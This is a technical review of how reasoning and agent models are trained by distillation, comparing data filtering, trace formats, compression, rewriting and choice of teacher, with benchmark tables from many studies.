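Many developers sample several answers to each question and train only on those that pass a check, a method they call rejection sampling. The check may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or have another model judge the answer. If there is no answer key, developers can keep the answers that agree with the majority.

To test this, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers per subject, applied each rule, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They also trained a student on all 63,200.

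| Answers kept | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Those agreeing with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Those a GPT model judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Shortest | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |

No rule clearly did better than keeping every answer, so they dropped the filtering step. In programming, every rule in the table did better than keeping a random half of the answers, but in mathematics none did. A developer who can train on only half the answers may therefore still gain from choosing them by rule in programming. Gaps of about a point mean little here, because the standard errors of about half a point come from testing the same trained student repeatedly and leave out variation between training runs.

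### The finished set

The final set, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. With sixteen answers per question, it covers only about 75,000 questions. The answers came from QwQ-32B, which had proved a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on this set and compared the result, OpenThinker3-7B, with DeepSeek's own small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

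| Test | Student before | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 (held out) | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 70.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (held out) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (held out) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
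| Average of all twelve tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, a different teacher and a different starting model, Qwen2.5-Math, so the lead of 12.4 points can't be attributed to the data set alone. The large gains on held-out tests do show that the recipe works beyond the tests used to develop it. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions on which neither model beat the original student.

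Other developers have reused the questions more freely than the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes the reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3's science examples to train the version of its model that replies without long reasoning. It also keeps prompts from older data sets but replaces the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from GPT-4.1. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says that fine-tuning sets now contain about a million prompts and that getting the prompts is often the hardest part.

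### Sets of about a thousand examples

Two groups argued in early 2025 that a reasoning model can be trained on very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer them. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a random subject area and a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 areas.

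They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these and on other selections from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the selected thousand examples gave nearly the same results as training on the full pool, and took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. On AIME, the model trained on the selected thousand solved 15 problems, and the one trained on the full pool solved 16. Selection mattered much less on MATH500, where training on a random thousand gained 6.6 points, compared with 9 for the selected thousand.

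In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut tens of millions of problems to 817 by removing those that strong models solved too easily. They collected solutions from people and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and chose among the rest for clear structure and frequent checking. The same 32-billion-parameter student rose from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME 2024. It averaged 72.8 over ten tests, compared with 58.3 when trained on OpenThoughts' earlier set of 114,000 examples.

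Both groups concluded that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason, and that a few good examples brought it out. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0 on AIME. They also compared three sets of 500 questions of differing difficulty, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Switching from easy problems to past AIME problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, which agrees with OpenThoughts' results on difficulty.

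The claim that 817 examples beat 114,000 is weak because much of LIMO's advantage may have come from how its creators, Ye and colleagues, trained the rival model. LIMO's student averaged 81.3 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, while the model they trained on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples averaged 70.4. When Guha and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the OpenThoughts set, it averaged 83.7 on the same tests, though the training and test settings differed.

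Small sets also seem to need a large student. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Bespoke-Stratos, an early set of 17,000 answers, scored 63.3 on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 14.3 in Guha and colleagues' tests, no better than the 15.0 the student scored before this training. Guha and colleagues also trained their own 7-billion-parameter student on LIMO and on a later version of the s1 set, and both resulting models did worse than the one trained on OpenThoughts3. Even at 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's model trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, against 50.0 for the s1 model. A thousand examples can therefore bring out much of a strong model's ability, but developers have reached much higher scores with more data.

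### The same choices for agents

An agent works on a task over many turns, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A training example for an agent is the record of a whole run. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied the stage-by-stage method to such tasks in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs at a time.

The source of the tasks again mattered most. Across 95 ways of producing tasks, the student's score on 100 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified ranged from zero to 32.3%. Mixing sources helped more than it had for reasoning questions. With the best four sources combined, the student averaged 18.2 on three tests, against 16.7 with the best source alone, which had mainly improved software repair. Selecting tasks that drew long answers from GPT-5 gave 17.4, against 14.1 for random selection. Selecting tasks with the shortest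 answers also beat random selection, at 16.0, so difficulty cannot fully explain the gains.

Raoof and colleagues kept their 10,000 tasks fixed and added more runs of each, and the gains stopped between 31,600 and 100,000 runs. Scores kept rising when they also had a model reword 997 of the original questions into more than 21,000 versions. This shows that a developer can't keep improving a model just by adding answers to the same questions. It is consistent with the earlier results, in which repeated answers replaced new questions within a fixed total. Training on the final 100,000 runs raised Qwen3-32B's average score over seven tests from 22.8 to 44.8.

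### Why wrong answers may do little harm

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, all of which count towards the training loss, and a wrong final answer takes up only a few of them. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two models to grade the working in samples of 10,000 wrong-answer traces, which rated most of it correct. Replacing about 10,000 such traces with correct ones produced a student model of similar ability. Only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set were correct, but Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

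Adding wrong answers to the training data can even help. Yu and colleagues found that students trained only on wrong-answer traces kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics. They also trained a small student on 512 correct traces, and it averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised the average to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

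Discarding wrong answers also shifts the training set toward easy questions. Suppose a teacher solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten, and the developer draws sixteen answers to each. On average, the developer keeps 14.4 answers to the easy problem and 1.6 to the hard one, so the easy problem's share of the answers rises from 50% to 90%. In OpenThoughts' experiments, the student learned more from hard questions, so this shift could cancel the benefit of removing errors.

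Filtering by checking answers may remove questions that have no checkable answer, such as proofs. Removing proofs from the earlier OpenThoughts set lowered a student's average score from 41.9 to 39.4. The checker can also reject good answers. When Guha and colleagues replaced a model's judgments of the answers with a program that must extract and compare the final formula, the set shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's AIME 2025 score fell from 44.0 to 22.7.

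In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) replaced tests with a much looser check for coding agents. A teacher changes some code and describes the change, then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The score is the share of lines in the first version that reappear in the second. Applying this check more or less strictly made almost no difference to the student at the scales they tried. They argue that a run can teach a student to read an instruction and find its way around a codebase even when the final code is wrong.

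### When checking still matters

A larger student may gain more from clean data. On the earlier OpenThoughts set, Guha and colleagues found that checking answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. One comparison at each size is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to apply the small student's result to every model.

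Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than scattered ones because the student can learn the pattern. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the training text referred to the known correct diagnosis. The student learned to write such references on new cases, where it had been given no diagnosis, and usually named the wrong disease. On 604 cases where it did this, its accuracy was 2.7%, compared with 10.6% for a student trained after most of those phrases had been removed. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes only cases where the first student made this error, but filtering also helped overall. Checking the final diagnoses in the training data would not have caught the problem, because they were all correct.

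How strictly to filter programs depends on how demanding the tests are. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compares sets of 70,000 examples and finds that a developer can safely keep programs that fail a few tests if the tests are demanding, but that doing so with simple tests lets in too much bad code.

Checking probably matters most when the answer is short. A wrong answer of one or two words includes no correct reasoning, so the error makes up most of what the student learns from that example.

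## Final answers, explanations and full reasoning traces as training text

A developer can train the student on the teacher's final answer alone, on an answer with a short explanation, or on a full reasoning trace. The table shows all three for this problem: A plane has 12 rows of 8 seats, and passengers may use only three quarters of the seats in each row. How many seats stay empty?

| Kind of text | Text after the question |
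|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 |
| Short explanation | The plane has 12 × 8 = 96 seats. A quarter of them stay empty, and 96 ÷ 4 = 24. |
| Long trace | There are 12 rows of 8 seats, so 96 seats. Three quarters of 96 is 72, so the answer is 72. Wait, that is how many people can sit down, and the question is about empty seats. 96 − 72 = 24. Let me check by row. Three quarters of 8 is 6, which leaves 2 empty, and 12 × 2 = 24. Both ways agree, so the answer is 24. |

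Real traces are even longer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of more than 400 words for this problem, written by an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model checks that 12 × 8 is 96 by adding 80 and 16, and it works out three quarters of 8 twice.

### Why the working helps

The working gives the student more to learn from. Training on the bare answer can only make "24" more probable after this question, which the student can achieve by memorising the pair. Training on the explanation also makes the student more likely to multiply rows by seats and take a quarter of the total, steps that recur in thousands of other problems.

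The working also gives the student more computation when it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. To write "24" straight away, it has to do the whole problem within that amount. If it writes "96" first, it can read that number back and only has to divide it by 4. Write x for the question, a for the answer and r for the working. The student's chance of giving the answer is

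P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

If a model has a 5% chance of writing the correct answer, "24", directly, but a 95% chance of getting each of three small steps right, working through the steps raises its chance of success to 86%.

Errors build up over a longer solution. If each of twenty steps is 95% reliable, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time. If the student checks its work and corrects half of its mistakes, each step becomes 97.5% reliable and the whole solution succeeds 60% of the time. The checking in a long trace can therefore help a lot on a hard problem, though it is mostly unnecessary on an easier one like the plane seats.

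### Explanations as extra training targets

An experiment from 2023 separates the two benefits. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write short explanations for the answers in four data sets. They trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, on two tasks, marked by different prefixes: giving the answer and writing the explanation. The total loss was

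L = L(answer) + λ L(explanation)

where λ sets the weight of the explanations. In testing, they asked only for the answer, so the student did no extra computation and any gain came from the extra training targets. They also tried the more obvious arrangement, in which the student writes the explanation and then the answer as one text.

| Training text | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
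| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Explanation, then answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Explanation and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The first two tests measure whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems. Training on the extra targets raised scores by 1.1 to 6.0 points. Having the student write the explanation before the answer made almost no difference, probably because such a small model writes poor reasoning and then follows it. The benefit of extra steps depends on the student getting most of them right.

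Hsieh and colleagues also reported that a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI using 80% of the training data. The T5 was trained for this one task with human-written answers, while PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about general ability.

Later in 2023, Microsoft used explanations to train Orca, a general chatbot. Its developers took existing questions, instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to justify their answers step by step, and trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on millions of the replies. Orca scored 49.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna, which had the same base model, and 48.9% for ChatGPT. Orca also had far more training examples than Vicuna's 70,000 conversations, so its gain over Vicuna can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

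### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Long traces with checking and backtracking came from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large base model that received rewards only for correct final answers and the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its work.

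These traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore started with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It then sampled many answers, kept the good ones and assembled about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 had reasoning traces. In January 2025, it released six Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on these examples without reinforcement learning.

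| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on the examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B, trained on the examples | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on the examples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on the examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B, trained on the examples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
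| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

These are DeepSeek's own figures. Guha and colleagues got lower scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, so comparing rows within this table is safer than comparing them with results from elsewhere.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen 32B on both tests. Using their scores as a rough starting point, DeepSeek's student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on the mathematics contest and 58% on the science questions. This fits the earlier finding that students learn methods more easily than facts.

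The second-to-last row of the table shows how a small model performs without a teacher. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, and the result scored 25.6 points lower than the student on AIME. The same approach had worked on DeepSeek's far larger base model, probably because reinforcement learning can only reward good solutions that the model already finds by itself, and a smaller model finds fewer of them. The teacher's traces supply those solutions. DeepSeek tried this on only one size of small model. The student's low training cost also excludes the cost of training R1.

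### Answers, summaries and full traces compared

R1's traces are public, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide their models' full traces or replace them with shorter summaries. Developers therefore need to know how much a smaller model can learn from a summary. Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama-3.2-3B on about 5,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and, separately, on 5,000 competition problems from MATH. They describe the text from the three commercial models both as traces and as summaries, and it included working as well as answers.

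| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Bare answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Working from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Working from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Working from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from an open 7B model | about 57% | 15.17% |

The model's starting score on GSM8K was 0.76%, or 10 of 1,319 problems. That score reflects how a base model responds to questions more than how well it does arithmetic, so the large gain overstates the improvement in arithmetic.

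Most of the gain on GSM8K came from writing out the steps. Learning where to put the final answer explains little of it, because the student trained on bare answers had learned that too and still scored only 3.43%. The base model may already have known the arithmetic, however, and only picked up the habit of writing out steps. Its score with a few worked examples in the prompt would help show whether it did, but the comparison doesn't include that score.

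The other results suggest that the student mostly learned to use ability it already had. Its GSM8K scores differed by at most about 5 points across four teachers, and training on summaries worked nearly as well as training on full traces. If the student had been learning arithmetic from the text, the amount of detail should have mattered more.

On MATH, where the student is more likely to lack the methods, training on the working raised the score by only 1 to 5 points more than training on bare answers. With Claude as the teacher, bare answers produced two thirds of the student's rise to 16.33%. The open teacher scored 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH, so its student closed about 65% of the gap on GSM8K and 23% on MATH. Allouah and colleagues cut this teacher off after about 1,000 tokens, which is short for competition problems and may have lowered the MATH score.

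They also examined a public set of GSM8K traces that another group had rewritten to make them less useful for imitation. The rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2. That group reported that the rewriting cut a Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, as one would expect if the rewritten traces were little more than bare answers.

### Shortening the traces

Long traces take longer to train on and teach the student to write long answers, which take more compute to generate. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, asked how much a developer loses by shortening them. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B and had two other models rewrite each one, keeping the essential steps. Llama 70B cut the traces to 14% of their original length and Ministral 14B to 9%.

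They then trained students for one epoch, some in full and others with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They averaged accuracy over tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge.

| Student | Parameters trained | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | LoRA | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
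| Qwen3.5 0.8B | All | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | LoRA | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | All | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 55.0% |

Full traces gave the best results every time, including with a second teacher, gpt-oss-120B, which writes traces about half as long as Qwen's. With the Qwen teacher, shortening the traces usually lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Across both teachers, shortening made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. That could be a good trade for a developer who will run the student millions of times.

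The worst answer-only scores come from broken output rather than lost knowledge. After full training on answers alone, both Qwen students kept writing until they hit the length limit on almost every question, and the Llama student wrote two tokens. In the LoRA rows, which are a fairer comparison, the answer-only students trailed by 7 to 14 points, far less than on GSM8K. Many of these tests are multiple choice, and a student can often pick the right option by recalling a fact.

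The effect of shortening traces also varied by subject. Scores fell most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the three larger students. Griot and colleagues think this is because medical traces are dense with drug names and doses, which leaves little to cut. In mathematics, the Llama student scored 70.2% after training on shortened traces and 67.1% after training on full ones. When trained on full traces, it often reached the length limit before giving an answer.

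To test whether the rewriting itself mattered, Griot and colleagues also cut the original traces to the length of Ministral's versions. The smaller students usually did worse when trained on the cut traces, probably because cutting often removed the steps that produce the answer. The cut text was easier to predict, so training loss was lower even where test accuracy was worse. A developer who chooses training text by its loss could therefore pick text that produces a less accurate student.

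Studies disagree about whether shortened traces make the student write less. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) removed 30% of the tokens from short GSM8K solutions, and the student's own solutions shrank almost in proportion, from 189 tokens to 134. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that students trained on long traces stayed wordy even after compression. This may be because the student copies the style of a trace as well as its length, and a rambling trace can still ramble after words are cut. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote a median of 316 reasoning tokens when trained on the chopped traces, compared with 148 when trained on Ministral's rewritten versions of the same length.

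In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues tried the simpler method of dropping every example whose trace was over a length limit. Students did better when the limit was higher.

### Rewriting traces for the student

A developer can also rewrite a trace to suit a particular student. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. Their method, REDIST, starts from the student's own attempts. A second model corrects each attempt using the passages and, if the attempt's answer was wrong, the right answer. The developer then gives each version to an untrained copy of the student and keeps the one that makes the copy most likely to produce the right answer.

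They trained Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, MuSiQue, and tested it on that set and three others.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| Rewritten traces | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

On MuSiQue, the training task, bare answers worked almost as well as rewritten traces. But training on bare answers lowered the student's scores on 2Wiki and QuALITY, while training on rewritten traces raised its 2Wiki score by 17 points. A developer who tested only on MuSiQue would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered. For all four students that Li and colleagues tried, bare answers also beat the student's unedited traces on MuSiQue but lost to them on 2Wiki. Each score comes from at most 1,000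 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The 2Wiki score fell from 68.6% to 48.3% when the second model wrote new traces without seeing the student's attempt, instead of starting from it.

The experiments also show how to divide the loss between the trace and the answer. In a text with 297 tokens of reasoning and a 3-token answer, the answer contributes only 1% of the error terms. REDIST gives it more weight:

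L = (1 − α) L(whole text) + α L(answer)

With α = 0.15, the answer's share in this example rises to about 16%.

| Where the loss falls | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally (α = 0) | 59.2% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Extra weight on the answer (α = 0.15) | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| Answer only (α = 1) | 57.3% | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| Trace only | 40.4% | 47.8% | 44.3% |

All four students trained on the same rewritten text. With α = 1, the student still saw the trace as context but was not trained to write it, and the gains on other tests disappeared. Training on the trace alone did badly everywhere. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes one way trace-only training can fail, in which students often kept reasoning when asked for a summary.

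In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) rewrote the reasoning but kept the teacher's answers. The training set was 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Qwen model wrote new reasoning for each answer in the Qwen family's usual style. Wang then trained Qwen3.5-9B on either the new reasoning or the reasoning that came with the data. The new reasoning raised the student's score from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of small programming tasks. Scores on three general-knowledge tests barely differed.

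Wang suggests that a student learns more easily from a familiar style, which would fit the result for REDIST. The evidence here is weaker. The first gain is six of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+, and each result comes from one training run. On HumanEval+, the student trained on the original reasoning scored 66.5%, then 33.5%, then 64.6% at different points in training. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five points tested. The original reasoning may also have been one of Anthropic's summaries, in which case the traces differ in more than style. Wang also promotes a service that supplies rewritten traces.

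### Losing the trace in later training

A student that has learned to reason from traces can stop writing them if it is later fine-tuned on answers alone. Most data sets for adapting a model to a new task have answers but no traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, on chemistry answers without traces for three epochs. Throughout training, they measured how often each model still wrote a complete trace.

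On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces entirely, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the damage on other tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of the problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It got 98% right when it wrote a trace, which implies about 53% when it did not. The two groups contain different problems, so the missing trace may not account for the whole difference, but the model could clearly still reason well when it wrote a trace.

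The layout of the training text had a large effect. A developer with no reasoning traces can leave the trace out or insert an empty one, which is just an opening marker followed by a closing marker. Training DeepSeek's Llama student without the trace cut the share of its GSM8K answers with a complete trace to 58%, while training it with an empty one kept the share at 100%. Qwen3-8B did better with the trace left out, even though its standard template inserts an empty one.

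An empty trace does harm because training on its markers makes the closing marker more probable right after the opening one. The simplest remedy is to mask the empty trace, as developers already mask the prompt. Masking preserved most of the reasoning on GSM8K for three of the four models and still let them learn chemistry, though Qwen3-8B learned less of it, reaching 44% to 47%.

Twist and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini write traces for the chemistry data. With these, Qwen3-8B reached 55% in chemistry and kept its reasoning. Olmo-3-7B did worse with the same traces, completing its own traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% when the developers masked an empty trace. It usually failed by starting a trace and not finishing it, so giving it more traces to imitate did not address the problem.

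## Why the strongest teacher is often not the best one

Weaker models often produce better students than the model with the highest test scores. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teachers with 5 students, all of them base models. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 competition mathematics problems three times. Yang and colleagues trained every student on each resulting set of traces for 8 or 10 epochs, then averaged its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

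Part of their results, with the teachers in order of their own scores on the same tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Tokens per trace | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,887 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 12,571 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,078 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
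| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 2,552 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,146 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 3,643 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |

Qwen-2.5-7B scored highest after training on traces from QwQ-32B, the weakest of three teachers. It scored 52.0 with QwQ-32B's traces, 47.3 with DeepSeek-R1's and 40.7 with GPT-OSS-120B's. A teacher much smaller than its student can also work well. Qwen-3-14B scored 76.8 after training on Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's traces, within a point of the best result for that student.

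The choice of student affected scores more than the choice of teacher. After training on the same R1 traces, Qwen-3-14B scored 77.1 and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 28.1, a gap of 49 points. Changing the teacher moved any one student's score by at most 23 points.

Picking the highest-scoring teacher would have worked fairly well here, but partly by luck. With Qwen-3-30B, the strongest teacher, each student scored between 0.2 and 3.1 points lower than with its best teacher. Qwen-3-235B scored only 1.1 points lower than Qwen-3-30B on the tests, yet with it the students scored between 5.6 and 8.5 points lower than with their best teachers.

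Students' scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.23 with their teachers' own scores and 0.01 with their teachers' parameter counts. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

### Similar findings for chat, programming and agents

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had already found this pattern in chat models. The study compared 20 teachers by training five students, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on sets of 100,000 answers. GPT models then judged each student's answers against GPT-4's. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

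In another test, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student. The student won 5.7% of comparisons on average when trained on GPT-4's answers, 16.2% when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's, and 12.1% when trained on Qwen2.5-7B's.

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last as a teacher because it writes shorter answers, which the judges rate lower. This is plausible, since students with longer answers also won more votes in the 2023 experiments on LLaMA. But one of the two tests adjusts for length, and GPT-4's student still came last on it, with 6.6% against 19.2% for Qwen2.5-72B's student. The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-4's student, because its answers were judged against those of GPT-4, whose style it had been trained to imitate.

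Tests with checkable answers are more convincing than judges' votes. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues had QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus answer the same questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each model's answers. QwQ was the best teacher in every subject. Its student averaged 1.9 points more than R1's when trained on programming questions and 2.6 points more when trained on mathematics questions. But R1 itself beat QwQ by 9 points on CodeElo (competitive programming), 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench (problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam). Raoof and colleagues also report that the agent with the best benchmark scores was not necessarily the best teacher of other agents.

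### Text that is unexpected but plausible

One way to judge whether a teacher suits a student is to measure the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text before training. Text that is very familiar or very unfamiliar to the student does not work well. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the most familiar traces came from Magistral-Small, with an average surprisal of 0.55 per token, and training on them gave a score of 47.6. The least familiar came from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36, and gave a score of 42.7. Qwen-3-8B's traces fell in between, at 0.65, and gave a score of 52.0. A student has little to learn from text it would have written anyway, and it may struggle to copy text very unlike its own.

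Yang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the token's rank among everything the student could have written next. The student's likeliest token has rank 1. If the student gives three other tokens a higher probability, the rank is 4. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

with both sums running over the trace's tokens. A lower ratio is better. The cap of 100 keeps a few very strange tokens from dominating the total.

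The first row below uses real figures for a phrase by GPT-OSS-20B, as measured on Qwen-2.5-7B. The other two rows are invented.

| Four tokens | Ranks | Surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check no extra trick" | 153, 504, 18, 1,414 | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91, 10.69 | 318 / 32.5 = 9.8 |
| A phrase the student would have written | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 4 / 0.3 = 13.3 |
| An unexpected but plausible phrase | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2.3, 3.0, 0.5, 1.6 | 8 / 7.4 = 1.1 |

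The clipped phrase from GPT-OSS has a high ratio because three of its four tokens rank far down the student's list of likely next tokens. The predictable phrase has a high ratio because its surprisal is close to zero. In the third phrase, the student gives the first token a probability of only 10%, but still ranks it second. The student's pretraining probably included such text without making it the student's usual output, so training only has to strengthen an existing pattern.

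Over whole traces the differences are much smaller:

| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank, capped | Ratio | Score of Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
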